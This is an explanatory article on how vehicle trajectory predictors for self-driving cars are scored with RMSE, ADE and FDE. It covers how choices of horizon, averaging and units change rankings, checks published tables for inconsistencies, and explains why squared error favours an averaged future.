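# RMSE and Average Displacement Error in Vehicle Trajectory Prediction, and What They Miss About Driving Safety

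## How a self-driving car predicts the motion of surrounding vehicles

Vehicle trajectory prediction is the part of automated driving that estimates where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these estimates to plan its own path, since a gap that is open now may have closed by the time the car reaches it. Researchers mostly evaluate the estimates by measuring the distance in metres between a vehicle's predicted and actual positions. They usually summarise these distances with root-mean-square error (RMSE) or average displacement error (ADE). Both are easy to compute and can be used to rank models, but it is much harder to tell whether a lower error means a safer car.

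The ego vehicle is the automated vehicle that makes the predictions, and the surrounding vehicles are the others near it. The predictor is the model that predicts the surrounding vehicles' future positions from their recent motion. The planner uses those predicted positions to choose the ego vehicle's motion.

The predictor and planner are two of the five stages that Kapse (2026) lists in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) dates this design to the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. Separate stages let one team improve the predictor while another works on the cameras. End-to-end driving instead trains one neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. A purely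 end-to-end system produces no predicted paths of surrounding vehicles, so RMSE and ADE can't be applied to it. Hybrid systems train all the stages together but keep a prediction stage.

### One scene on a highway

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, the ego vehicle is travelling at 33 m/s (about 120 km/h) in the middle lane of a three-lane highway. A car 20 m ahead in the right lane is travelling at 30 m/s, and a truck 40 m ahead of it in the same lane is travelling at 22 m/s. The car gains 8 m on the truck every second, so at these speeds it would reach the truck in 5 s. Before then, its driver has to brake or move left into the ego vehicle's lane.

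The ego vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) pick up both vehicles. Perception software detects them in each frame and tracks them by matching each one to the same vehicle in the previous frame. This produces a short list of positions for each vehicle, one per time step.

This list is the predictor's main input. *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) presents a highway predictor that takes the last 3 s of positions for the vehicle being predicted and for every vehicle within 90 feet (27 m) ahead or behind it in the same or an adjacent lane. In the scene above, the truck is still 40 m ahead of the car, so this predictor would get no information about the one object that is about to make the driver react. The truck would enter the input only about 1.5 s later.

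The predictor then outputs future positions at successive time steps, up to 5 s ahead. Deo and Trivedi's model gives a probability for each of six manoeuvres (keep lane, change left or change right, each with or without braking) and a probability distribution over future positions for each manoeuvre.

The planner then uses the predicted paths to rule out ego paths that lead towards a collision, and picks a safe action from those that remain (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*). If the car is predicted to brake behind the truck, the ego vehicle can keep its speed and pass. If the car is predicted to move left, the ego vehicle will soon be 20 m or less (about 0.6 s of travel) behind a slower vehicle, and the planner should choose to brake or move into the left lane. The control software turns that choice into steering and pedal commands.

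Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses software that predicts about 8 s ahead and recalculates its predictions every tenth of a second, according to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*. A bad prediction for 5 s from now is therefore often harmless, because dozens of newer ones will replace it before then. It does harm when the self-driving car has already acted on it, or when the correction comes too late for the car to brake.

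Errors also pass from one stage to the next. If the tracker gets another car's speed wrong, the predictor works from an incorrect history, and the planner has no independent way to detect the error. Most prediction benchmarks leave this problem out because, as Wang and colleagues note, they supply clean, curated histories, which a car on the road does not get.

### History, horizon and ground truth

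Testing a predictor requires setting three quantities first. The history is the stretch of past motion the predictor receives. The prediction horizon is how far into the future a predicted position lies. The sampling rate is the number of positions per second, in hertz (Hz). Wang and colleagues define the task as a function that maps observations from the last T_h seconds to a probability distribution over what happens in the next T_f seconds.

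Research groups choose different settings. The first row below shows how Deo and Trivedi split NGSIM, a set of recordings from two US highways. The other rows show the standard settings that Wang and colleagues list for three urban driving datasets.

| Recordings | History | Longest horizon | Sampling rate | Future positions per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 3 s | 5 s | 10 Hz | 50 |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 10 Hz | 60 |
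| Waymo Open Motion | 1 s | 8 s | 10 Hz | 80 |
| nuScenes | 2 s | 6 s | 2 Hz | 12 |

(Deo and Trivedi keep only every second position, which leaves their network 25 future points.)

An error in metres is hard to interpret without knowing how far ahead the model predicts and how often positions are sampled. Predicting a vehicle's position 8 s ahead is harder than predicting it 3 s ahead, and an average over 8 s combines the easier early positions with the harder late ones. The sampling rate has a smaller but not negligible effect. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) removed positions from the 5 s histories in Argoverse 2 and trained a small neural network separately for each sampling rate. Its average error over the next 6 s was 3.11 m with ten positions per second, 3.21 m with five and 3.75 m with one.

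The ground truth is the vehicle's recorded path. To score a predictor, researchers take an 8 s piece of a recording, give the predictor the first 3 s, and compare its prediction with the remaining 5 s. The prediction can start at any moment with enough recording before and after it, so a vehicle recorded for a minute can supply around 500 overlapping test cases.

Scoring predictions against recordings is attractive mainly because it requires no manual labelling. A researcher who wants software to recognise pedestrians in photographs normally has to pay people to mark the pedestrians, but a traffic recording already shows where vehicles went in the 5 s after a prediction. "We don't need to label any data by hand," Zoox's prediction director, Kai Wang, told Amazon Science, "because our data show where things actually moved".

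The recording shows what each driver did, but a person or a program still has to turn the raw video and laser points into tracks. Older driving datasets relied on human annotators for this, at considerable cost, according to *PPT* (2024), a paper on training predictors with rough tracks. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, found hand labelling too expensive for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds more than 570 hours of driving. They used automatic labelling software that runs after the drive. It produces better tracks than the software in the car because it has plenty of computing power and can use later frames as well as earlier ones. They note that many other datasets take the tracks from the recording car's own perception system, errors included. The tracks used as ground truth are therefore estimates too,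 though usually good ones, and part of any measured prediction error may come from errors in them.

### Why one past does not settle the future

A car's motion is difficult to predict mainly because it depends on the driver's intentions and habits, which no sensor measures. For example, the last 3 s of motion of the car behind the truck look the same whether its driver is about to brake or pull out. A turn signal would help distinguish the two, if the driver uses it and the system detects it.

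Vehicles also react to one another. A driver behind a slow truck may want to change lanes but stay put on seeing the ego vehicle approach fast, or may no longer need to move because the truck speeds up. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe a more dangerous chain of reactions, in which someone cuts off a neighbouring car and its driver brakes hard or swerves into the ego vehicle's lane. A predictor that treats each vehicle separately will miss such chains. The ego vehicle is part of them too, because its braking or accelerating changes what the others do next. If the predictor runs before the planner has chosen the ego vehicle's action, that action is not yet available as an input.

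The same past motion can lead to several quite different futures. Researchers call a prediction multimodal when it includes more than one of them, usually with a probability for each, such as 60% that the car brakes and 40% that it moves left. A recording contains only the future that happened. If the car braked, a predictor that gave the lane change 40% looks partly wrong, even though that probability may have been reasonable.

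### The constant-velocity baseline and learned predictors

The simplest predictor assumes that a vehicle will keep its present speed and direction. In Gadzhiev and Morochko's version, the software calculates a velocity from the last two recorded positions and extends it in a straight line. Over 5 s, the car travels 150 m at 30 m/s and the truck travels 110 m. This closes the 40 m gap, so the constant-velocity baseline predicts that the car will touch the truck's rear bumper, because it assumes that neither driver will react.

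Assuming constant velocity fails in this scene, but it does much better on average because vehicles usually go straight at a steady speed. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately chose test vehicles that do not, so that easy cases wouldn't dominate the results. Gadzhiev and Morochko classified about 74% of the recorded paths in the Argoverse 2 test set as straight. The constant-velocity baseline had an average error there of 4.40 m over 6 s. Assuming constant acceleration instead gave an error of 10.24 m, probably because small errors in positions a tenth of a second apart produce large errors in acceleration. Using positions a full second apart reduced that error to 5.98 m.

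Learned predictors are neural networks. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers over many thousands of recorded examples until its outputs are close to the paths the vehicles took. Many of these networks also use lanes, traffic lights and the motion of neighbouring vehicles as input. Wang and colleagues report that such networks now dominate the prediction benchmarks.

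A neural network can predict motion more accurately than the constant-velocity baseline, but the gain needs checking each time. Gadzhiev and Morochko's network cut the average error by 29%, from 4.40 m to 3.11 m, using only the vehicle's own past motion. For pedestrians, though, constant velocity was still more accurate. In an early trial, when the network received only raw positions, its error on the validation data was 12.3 m, compared with 4.3 m for constant velocity. The network did not learn to account for speed until the researchers added the change from each position to the next as an extra input. Without the baseline for comparison, readers might not have realised how poor the 12.3 m error was.

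### Open loop, closed loop and the question of safety

All the scores so far come from open-loop evaluation, which compares outputs with a recording that does not react to them. Suppose the model predicts that the car will stay behind the truck, but in the recording the car pulls out. The software logs an error of a few metres and moves on to the next case. No planner is acting on the prediction, so no vehicle brakes in response.

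In closed-loop evaluation, the system drives in a simulator or on the road, and its outputs change what happens next. The same wrong prediction now lets the ego vehicle hold its speed while the car pulls out in front of it. The planner then has to recover if it can, and the vehicle behind may have to brake too. These tests reveal faults that an average over separate predictions can hide, such as Wang and colleagues' example of predictions that jump about from one moment to the next. In the highway scene, a predictor that switched between "brakes" and "pulls out" every tenth of a second could make the ego vehicle brake repeatedly, even if each single prediction scored reasonably well. However, simulator results are meaningful only if the simulated drivers react realistically, and tests on real roads are slow and can hurt people.

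Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after one of its robotaxis wrongly predicted the motion of a passenger car. The robotaxi, which was empty, and the car collided in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, without injuries. The robotaxi had slowed and steered right because its software expected the car to keep going, but the car stopped, Carrier Management (2025) reported. Zoox had updated the software on all the recalled vehicles by 17 April, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, the company gave the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that its vehicles could make at speeds over 40 mph (64 km/h).

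Suppose a car is creeping forward at walking pace, 1.4 m/s, and a predictor forecasts that it will continue at that speed, but it stops at once. Six seconds later, the predicted position is 8.4 m from the true one. The learned predictor that Gadzhiev and Morochko tested on Argoverse 2 had an average error of 8.25 m at that horizon. The kind of mistake that led to a recall could therefore look typical in a benchmark.

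Small errors are still desirable because the planner relies on the predicted positions, and it would have far fewer ways to fail if they were always right. But Wang and colleagues warn that a better prediction module does not necessarily make a better system. It remains to be settled how well a lower error in metres, measured on recordings, indicates the safety of the car that uses the predictor.

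## How RMSE, ADE and FDE are computed and how they differ

RMSE, ADE and FDE are all computed from the displacement error, which is the straight-line distance between a vehicle's predicted position and its recorded position at the same moment. If a car is 4 m further along the road than predicted and 3 m further to the left, the displacement error is 5 m. A test on recordings produces one such distance for every test case at every future time step. The three scores differ in which distances they include and in whether the distances are squared before averaging. These differences can change which of two models scores better.

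### From one distance to three scores

In symbols, the displacement error is

e(i, t) = √[(x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)²]

where i is the test case and t is the future time step. The recorded position in that case at that time step is (x, y), and the hats mark the predicted position (x̂, ŷ). On highway recordings, one coordinate usually runs along the road and the other across it.

With N test cases and T future time steps, the scores are

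RMSE(t) = √[(1/N) × Σᵢ e(i, t)²]

ADE = (1/(N × T)) × Σᵢ Σₜ e(i, t)

FDE = (1/N) × Σᵢ e(i, T)

Here Σᵢ means "add up over all test cases" and Σₜ means "add up over all future time steps".

RMSE at 5 s is the square root of the average of the N squared displacement errors at that horizon, expressed in metres. Computing it at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 s gives a row of five numbers. Deo and Trivedi scored their highway predictor by RMSE over a 5 s horizon in 2018, and papers on NGSIM still report such rows. ADE is a single number, the average of the unsquared displacement errors across all time steps. FDE is the same average taken only at the last time step. Two papers on highway predictors, *X-TRACK* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), give all three formulas in this form.

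ADE and FDE came to vehicle trajectory prediction from research on pedestrians. *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues, 2009), a paper on tracking several people at once, introduced the average displacement error. By 2016, researchers were training neural networks to predict where pedestrians would walk over the next 4.8 s, and they reported both the average and final errors. However, their written definition described the average as a mean square error, which isn't a distance. For errors of 1 m and 3 m, the mean distance is 2 m and the mean square is 5 m².

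Vehicle researchers adopted the names ADE and FDE, along with some of the confusion about how to compute them. Mo, Xing and Lv (2020) complained in *ReCoG* that many papers reported the two metrics without an equation, so readers couldn't tell whether the numbers were squared errors or their roots. Their own formulas use unsquared distances, as do most later papers.

### How two models can swap places

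Suppose two models predict the positions of the same five vehicles 5 s ahead. Model A is off by 1 m for four of the vehicles and by 11 m for the fifth. Model B is off by 4 m for all five.

| Model | Errors at 5 s (m) | Mean error (m) | RMSE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

Model A has the lower mean error but the higher RMSE because of one bad case. The squares of its five errors add up to 125 m², and 121 m² of that comes from the bad case. Without that case, its RMSE would be 1 m.

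A short identity makes the difference exact:

RMSE² = mean² + variance

The variance of the errors equals RMSE² minus the square of the mean error. If e is an individual error and m is the mean error, the variance is the average of (e − m)² over all cases. Expanding the square gives the average of e², minus 2m × m, plus m², which simplifies to the average of e² minus m². The average of e² is RMSE². The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the errors.

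For model A, the squared RMSE is 25 = 9 + 16, the squared mean error plus the variance, so the standard deviation is 4 m. For model B, it is 16 = 16 + 0, because its errors are all equal. The ranking flips when the extra variance of the model with the lower mean error exceeds its advantage in squared mean error. Here, model A's advantage is 16 − 9 = 7, and its extra variance is 16.

RMSE can't be lower than the mean of the same errors, and the two are equal only if every error is the same size. In *SIREN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of traffic around emergency vehicles, RMSE exceeded ADE for all nine predictors. ADE is below RMSE for practically every method, so only the size of the gap is informative, although *On-Demand Trajectory Predictions for Interaction Aware Highway Driving* (2019) treats an ADE below RMSE as a sign that a method sometimes predicts extreme cases.

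The identity also lets a reader recover the spread from a published table, provided it gives RMSE and FDE at the same horizon. *X-TRACK* includes such a comparison for highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. The researchers trained all the models on the same data and tested them on the same 2,747 cases. These are the 5 s results for two of the networks:

| Network | FDE (m) | RMSE at 5 s (m) | Spread from the identity (m) |
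|---|---|---|---|
| HSTA | 4.60 | 7.09 | 5.4 |
| MHA-LSTM | 4.72 | 6.06 | 3.8 |

HSTA's FDE is 12 cm lower than the other network's, but its RMSE is about a metre higher. The FDE difference could easily be chance, because HSTA's errors have a standard deviation of 5.4 m over 2,747 cases, which gives its FDE a standard error of about 10 cm. The RMSE gap seems less likely to be chance, but it may still come from very few cases. Fifteen errors of 50 m would be enough to produce the difference between the two networks' sums of squared errors.

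### The constant-velocity baseline on NGSIM

The same calculation works for the simplest predictor, which assumes constant velocity. *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues, 2019) tested this predictor on more than 1.5 million overlapping cases. A Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements, estimated each vehicle's speed and direction from 3 s of positions, and the predictor extended that motion for 5 s.

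They also reported the miss rate, which for one predicted path per case is the share of cases with a displacement error above 2 m. The spread in the table below is calculated from the identity, and the other columns are their results.

| Horizon | RMSE (m) | Mean error (m) | Spread (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 2% |
| 2 s | 1.81 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 20% |
| 3 s | 3.16 | 2.27 | 2.20 | 44% |
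| 4 s | 4.80 | 3.53 | 3.25 | 61% |
| 5 s | 6.70 | 4.99 | 4.47 | 71% |

At 5 s the spread is almost as large as the mean error, so "about 5 m off" describes a typical case poorly. The constant velocity prediction was within 2 m in 29% of cases, so the other 71% must have been off by 6.2 to 7.0 m on average for the overall mean to be 4.99 m.

The ratio of RMSE to mean error also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors followed a single bell curve centred on zero, RMSE could be at most 1.25 times the mean error. The ratio here is 1.34 at 5 s and 1.63 at 1 s, so there must be more very small and very large errors than a bell curve allows. A mixture of easy and hard cases would produce this pattern. Most drivers hold their speed for the next second, and a few are already braking or pulling out.

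The miss rate counts large errors but ignores their size. In the five-vehicle example, it is 20% for model A and 100% for model B, and model A's 11 m error counts the same as a 2.1 m error would. *CAMNet* (Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia, 2025) reports a real example from Argoverse 2. Constant velocity had a mean final error of 6.03 m and a miss rate of 94%, while a neural network called VRNN had a mean final error of 13.77 m but a miss rate of only 47%. If both figures are right, about half of the network's predictions were close and many of the others were very far off.

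One argument for squaring the errors is that a single error of 11 m may well be worse for a planner than several errors of 1 m. An argument against it is that some large errors come from faulty tracking data rather than the predictor. Suppose a predictor has an RMSE of 3 m over 1,000 cases, and the tracking software mixes up two vehicles in one of them, creating a false error of 50 m. RMSE rises to about 3.4 m, whereas the mean error rises by only about 5 cm. Mercat and colleagues note that NGSIM contains such tracking errors.

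### Why the error grows with the horizon

The constant-velocity baseline leaves out acceleration. If a vehicle has a constant acceleration a, its speed after t seconds differs from the predicted speed by a × t. This difference grows steadily from zero, so its average over those t seconds is half that, and multiplying the average by t gives a position error of ½at². Doubling the horizon therefore quadruples the error.

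Suppose the car in the highway scene with the slow truck brakes gently, at 2 m/s² for 4 s, slowing from 30 m/s to the truck's 22 m/s. The constant-velocity prediction is then off by 1 m after 1 s, 4 m after 2 s, 9 m after 3 s and 16 m after 4 s. The real car then stays at 22 m/s while the predicted car continues at 30 m/s, so the error reaches 24 m at 5 s.

Most of the NGSIM cases must have been much milder. Mercat and colleagues found a mean error of about 5 m after 5 s, which an unforeseen acceleration of just 0.4 m/s² would produce. That acceleration changes a car's speed by only 2 m/s in 5 s, which its driver might hardly notice.

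In Mercat and colleagues' results, RMSE grew about 9-fold between 1 s and 5 s, and the mean error about 11-fold. Both would have grown 25-fold if the error came only from the ½at² term. One reason for the slower growth is that some of the error comes from a slightly wrong estimate of the starting speed. That part grows only in proportion to time and matters most at short horizons.

The other reason is that drivers rarely hold the same acceleration for 5 s. The Kalman filter in the study models acceleration as random noise that takes a new value every 0.2 s. Random forward and backward accelerations partly cancel, so the position error grows as t^1.5, or about 11-fold between 1 s and 5 s. The mean error grew by a similar factor, though the match may be partly luck because other kinds of error also contribute to the mean.

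The errors of learned predictors also grow with the prediction horizon. In *GISNet*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2020) trained a network that combines the motion of neighbouring vehicles. Its RMSE on NGSIM rose roughly 10-fold, from 0.33 m at 1 s to 3.23 m at 5 s. Both errors were about half those of the constant-velocity model.

### What an average over time hides

ADE averages over time as well as over test cases, so it can't distinguish a steady error from a growing one. Here are two hypothetical predictors, C and D, with errors at whole seconds only:

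| Predictor | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| D | 0 m | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m | 8 m | 3 m | 8 m |

Predictor C is 3 m off after one second, which is nearly a lane width if the error is sideways. Predictor D is very accurate at first but poor at the end. A planner might treat the two predictors very differently, but they have the same ADE.

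The experiments in *X-TRACK* include a real pair of this kind. On highD, a diffusion model called cVMD had an ADE of 1.74 m, slightly better than the 1.84 m of iNATran, a transformer network. Their FDEs were 4.95 m and 3.95 m, so iNATran was a full metre better at the end. The RMSE rows show where they cross:

| Model | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cVMD | 0.26 m | 1.03 m | 2.27 m | 3.93 m | 5.99 m |
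| iNATran | 0.88 m | 1.62 m | 2.35 m | 3.58 m | 4.95 m |

The better choice depends on whether the planner needs accuracy in the first 3 s or later, a tradeoff that ADE alone does not show.

FDE has the opposite weakness, since it measures only the error at the last time step. A predicted path that swerves through the next lane and comes back can have an FDE of zero. Some researchers therefore also report the largest error anywhere along the path. *NaviAIS* (2026), a dataset for predicting the paths of ships, uses this measure along with the usual ones. For its constant-velocity baseline, the largest error was 9.67 on average, compared with an ADE of 4.80 and an FDE of 9.55 over the longest horizon. The extra measure adds little there because the error of a constant-velocity prediction is usually largest at the end, but it would add much more for a path that swerves and comes back.

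Reporting a separate RMSE value for each prediction horizon avoids mixing early and late errors, but each value still averages over all the vehicles and situations in the test.

### One set of predictions, many possible numbers

Papers use the names RMSE and ADE for several different calculations. The constant-velocity results of Mercat and colleagues can be used to calculate how much the resulting values differ. All the numbers below describe the same predictions. The two approximate values are interpolated between results that they reported at whole seconds.

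| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| RMSE at 5 s | 6.70 m |
| RMSE at 5 s, in feet | 22.0 ft |
| Mean error at 5 s (FDE) | 4.99 m |
| RMSE at 5 s per coordinate | 4.74 m |
| Pooled root mean square of the five RMSEs | 4.04 m |
| RMSE pooled over all 25 time steps | about 3.5 m |
| Plain mean of the five RMSEs | 3.44 m |
| Mean of the five mean errors | 2.50 m |
| ADE over all 25 time steps | about 2.1 m |

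The largest value in metres is more than three times the smallest, so a careless comparison between two papers could show an apparent improvement of two thirds even if the predictions were identical.

RMSE at 5 s uses only the errors at 5 s, while a pooled RMSE averages the squared errors over all time steps up to 5 s, including the early ones, where errors are small. For a constant-velocity model, pooling roughly halves the result. *AI2-Active Safety* (2025), a paper on collision warnings, gives the pooled formula, but its results table compares its RMSE at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 frames with other models' values at those horizons. On NGSIM, its model has an RMSE of 2.75 m at 50 frames (5 s), and the best competitor has 2.97 m. If 2.75 m is a pooled value, the new model is probably worse than the competitor at 5 s. But *AI2-Active Safety* may equally have calculated RMSE at each horizon and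 printed the wrong formula.

The RMSE formulas in *SemAgent* (2025) and *NaviAIS* average squared errors over the time steps of a single path, with no sum over test cases. The score then depends on whether the researcher averages the squared errors of all the cases before taking the root, or takes a root for each case and averages the roots. With the second method, each root at a single horizon is just the error for that case, so Model A would score 3 m, its mean error, instead of 5 m.

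Some papers reduce a model's five RMSEs, one for each prediction horizon, to a single number so that models are easier to compare. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses the plain mean for its headline result on NGSIM, a reduction from 1.74 m for an older model, BAT, to 1.67 m. BAT was much better at 1 s, with an RMSE of 0.23 m against 0.43 m, but the new model had lower errors at later horizons, which gave it the lower mean.

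The choice of average can also change a ranking. In the same table, the plain average of the five values is 1.74 m for BAT and 1.75 m for another model, C2F-TP. Squaring the values, averaging them and taking the root gives 2.12 m for BAT and 2.07 m for C2F-TP. The order changes because C2F-TP is better at 4 and 5 s, and squaring gives those horizons more weight. In the constant-velocity results, the 5 s value makes up 39% of the plain sum and 55% of the sum of squares.

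**Time steps.** The mean of the five mean errors at whole seconds is 2.50 m, but ADE over all 25 time steps is about 2.1 m because it includes the very small errors in the first second. The sampling rate also matters when a paper gives horizons in frames. Fifty frames last 5 s at NGSIM's 10 Hz, but only 2 s at highD's original 25 Hz. *AI2-Active Safety* uses the same frame numbers for both datasets, so its highD results are hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it resampled the recordings.

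RMSE depends on whether squared errors are averaged over positions or over individual coordinates. Each position has two coordinates, one along the road and one across it, which displacement error combines into a single distance. Common software functions for mean squared error instead average over every number they receive, so for N positions they divide the sum of squares by 2N rather than N. This lowers the RMSE by a factor of √2, turning 6.70 m into 4.74 m. *On-Demand Trajectory Predictions for Interaction Aware Highway Driving* scores only the position along the road.

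**Units.** NGSIM gives positions in feet, and most papers convert them to metres. Skipping the conversion makes RMSE more than three times as large, which a reader would probably notice. The mistake is harder to spot in negative log-likelihood (NLL), a score for predicted probabilities, and Mercat and colleagues could not tell whether some published NLL values used feet or metres. *LoRFT* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing vehicle paths from fixed highway cameras, reports errors in pixels because its cameras lack the calibration needed for metres. A pixel covers more road far from the camera than close to it, so equal pixel errors can represent very different distances.

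*LoRFT* includes a path at a given horizon only if the path extends that far. The 5 s value may therefore describe fewer vehicles than the 1 s value, and part of the difference between the two values may come from the change in vehicles.

Even with a fixed set of test cases, vehicles don't all count equally. According to Zhao and colleagues, the NGSIM section of US-101 is 640 m long. A car travelling at 20 m/s crosses it in 32 s, which leaves 24 s in which an 8 s test case can start. A car in a traffic jam at 5 m/s takes 128 s, which leaves 120 s. If researchers use every overlapping case, the slow car counts five times as much as the fast one. *X-TRACK* instead selected equal proportions of each scenario type so that lane-keeping would not dominate, which left only 471 test cases from NGSIM.

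### Tables that cannot be right

RMSE can't be lower than the mean of the same errors, so the identity can be used to check published results. *AI2-Active Safety* compares four assumptions about how the ego vehicle will move and reports a lower RMSE than ADE for every one, which is impossible under the printed formulas. With the ego vehicle's average past acceleration and turning rate, for example, ADE is 0.7432 m and RMSE is 0.6529 m.

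Averaging per coordinate would explain why the RMSE is below the ADE. Multiplying the RMSE by √2 to correct for this gives 0.92 m, which is above the ADE. The paper's mean absolute error (MAE) is also consistent with this explanation. Its formula adds the absolute errors along the two coordinates, and that sum is never less than the straight-line distance between the points. MAE should therefore be at least as large as ADE, but it is only 0.4216 m. Doubling it to undo an average over two coordinates gives 0.84 m. The same two corrections restore the right order for all four assumptions.

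*A POV-based Highway Vehicle Trajectory Dataset and Prediction Architecture* (Katariya, Alinezhad Noghre et al., 2023) has a similar problem. Its network, PishguVe, has an FDE of 1.76 m on NGSIM but an RMSE of 1.55 m at 5 s. If both numbers measure distance errors at the same final positions, the RMSE should be at least as large as the FDE. The paper's RMSE formula squares the difference between two paths without specifying whether that difference is a distance or is taken separately for each coordinate.

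This could greatly affect the comparison between PishguVe and CS-LSTM, the network of Deo and Trivedi. The table gives CS-LSTM an RMSE of 4.37 m and an FDE of 3.34 m, which are possible together. If only PishguVe's RMSE is an average per coordinate, its corrected value is about 2.19 m, and its advantage over CS-LSTM shrinks from 65% to 50%, which would still be a big improvement.

The same paper also uses inconsistent units. On its own camera dataset, it lists PishguVe's ADE as 20.75 pixels but its RMSE at 5 s as 57.88 m. An error of 57.88 m would be surprisingly large for a new state-of-the-art model, so the RMSE is presumably in pixels too.

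Other mistakes are in the formulas. *Vehicle trajectory prediction in top-view image sequences based on deep learning method* (Salahshoori nejad, Heravi and colleagues, 2021) prints an RMSE formula with no sum over test cases. It defines N as the number of regions in the image, and its network divides each image into 39. Taken literally, the formula divides a single displacement error by √39, or about 6.2, so the reported RMSE of 1.91 m at 5 s would correspond to a displacement error of almost 12 m. The reported value is much more likely to be a normal RMSE that the paper describes badly, but we can't confirm that from the formula.

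Many misprints are harmless. In *CAMNet*, the sum for ADE includes one more time step than the number it is divided by. This matters little if the extra step is the last observed position, because its error is then zero. The text of *GISNet* uses the same symbol for the predicted and recorded coordinates, but the intended meaning is clear.

Published code is more useful than a formula in these cases because it shows what the researchers averaged. Mercat and colleagues released their code so that others could reproduce the baseline, partly because different papers use the name "constant velocity" for different models.

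### Choosing the path to score

All these formulas use one predicted position per time step, but many predictors produce a probability distribution, so the researcher has to choose a single path from it. Deo and Trivedi take the most probable manoeuvre and use the centre of its distribution at each time step.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* uses the average of the predicted positions. Its predictor first estimates a vehicle's controls and then calculates the resulting motion. Because the equations of motion are not linear, calculating the motion from the average controls generally gives a different path from averaging the positions. For example, a car that turns slightly left or right ends up a little less far along the road than one that drives straight. If the two turns are equal, their controls average to driving straight, but the average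 of their end positions is a little behind the end of the straight path.

*On-Demand Trajectory Predictions for Interaction Aware Highway Driving* instead scores the whole distribution by averaging the error over all the positions it contains. Suppose a predictor gives equal probability to a position 2 m ahead of the true one and a position 2 m behind it. The average position has zero error, but the average error over the distribution is 2 m. Both are valid measures of different things, and the difference matters more when the two positions result from different driver decisions, such as braking or changing lanes.

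## How the scores treat several possible futures

When a driver could do two quite different things, the best single path to predict depends on the score. RMSE is lowest at the average of the possible positions, even if no driver would go there. ADE and FDE use unsquared distances, so they are lowest at the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the possible positions. Many predictors now give several paths or a probability distribution instead, but those outputs need their own scores, and the common ones can be misleading in other ways.

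### Why RMSE favours the average future

Suppose a surrounding vehicle is approaching a van stopped in the middle of a wide road. The driver has a 60% chance of passing 3.5 m to the left of the van's centre and a 40% chance of passing 3.5 m to the right, and the vehicle's past motion does not indicate which side the driver will choose. The average of the two positions is 0.6 × 3.5 − 0.4 × 3.5 = 0.7 m left of centre, where the vehicle would hit the van.

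Over many such cases, and counting only the sideways error, four single predictions would score as follows:

| Predicted position | Mean error (m) | RMSE (m) | Miss rate (2 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m left | 2.80 | 4.43 | 40% |
| 0.7 m left | 3.36 | 3.43 | 100% |
| Centre of the van | 3.50 | 3.50 | 100% |
| 3.5 m right | 4.20 | 5.42 | 60% |

The collision course has the lowest RMSE, and even the centre of the van beats both of the things the driver might really do.

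The same holds for any set of futures. If Y is the position the vehicle reaches, μ is the average of Y over the possible futures and c is the predicted position, then

mean of |Y − c|² = mean of |Y − μ|² + |μ − c|²

The first term on the right is the spread of the futures, which no prediction can change. The second is zero only if c = μ. Training a network on squared error therefore pushes it towards the conditional mean, which is the average future for the situation it observes. In the van case the spread is 11.76 m², so no single prediction can have an RMSE below 3.43 m.

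Mean distance, by contrast, is lowest at the left-hand option, which has a 60% chance. Each metre the prediction moves towards that option brings it 1 m closer to 60% of the outcomes and takes it 1 m further from the other 40%, so the mean error falls by 0.2 m. But if the odds were 50:50, every position between the two options would have the same mean error, including the middle of the van. With three options, the point with the lowest mean distance, called the geometric median, can also be away from all the outcomes. If a car at a crossroads is equally likely to end up 20 m down the left road, 20 m down the right road or 20 m straight ahead, the geometric median is about 11.5 m straight ahead, 8.5 m short of the nearest outcome.

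In 2018, Deo and Trivedi reported RMSE but warned that it is "skewed in favor of models that average the modes", where a mode is one of the distinct possible futures. In their example, a driver could accelerate and overtake on either side. The average of these two paths has the driver accelerating in lane, towards the vehicle in front.

Their own results fit the warning. They compared their six-manoeuvre network with a version that predicts a single bell curve for each future position. On NGSIM at 5 s, the manoeuvre version had a slightly worse RMSE (4.52 m against 4.37 m) but a better NLL (4.22 against 4.51), meaning it gave the recorded positions a higher probability density. RMSE counted only the most probable manoeuvre, so picking the wrong one led to large errors, while the single-curve version could predict a position between the possible manoeuvres.

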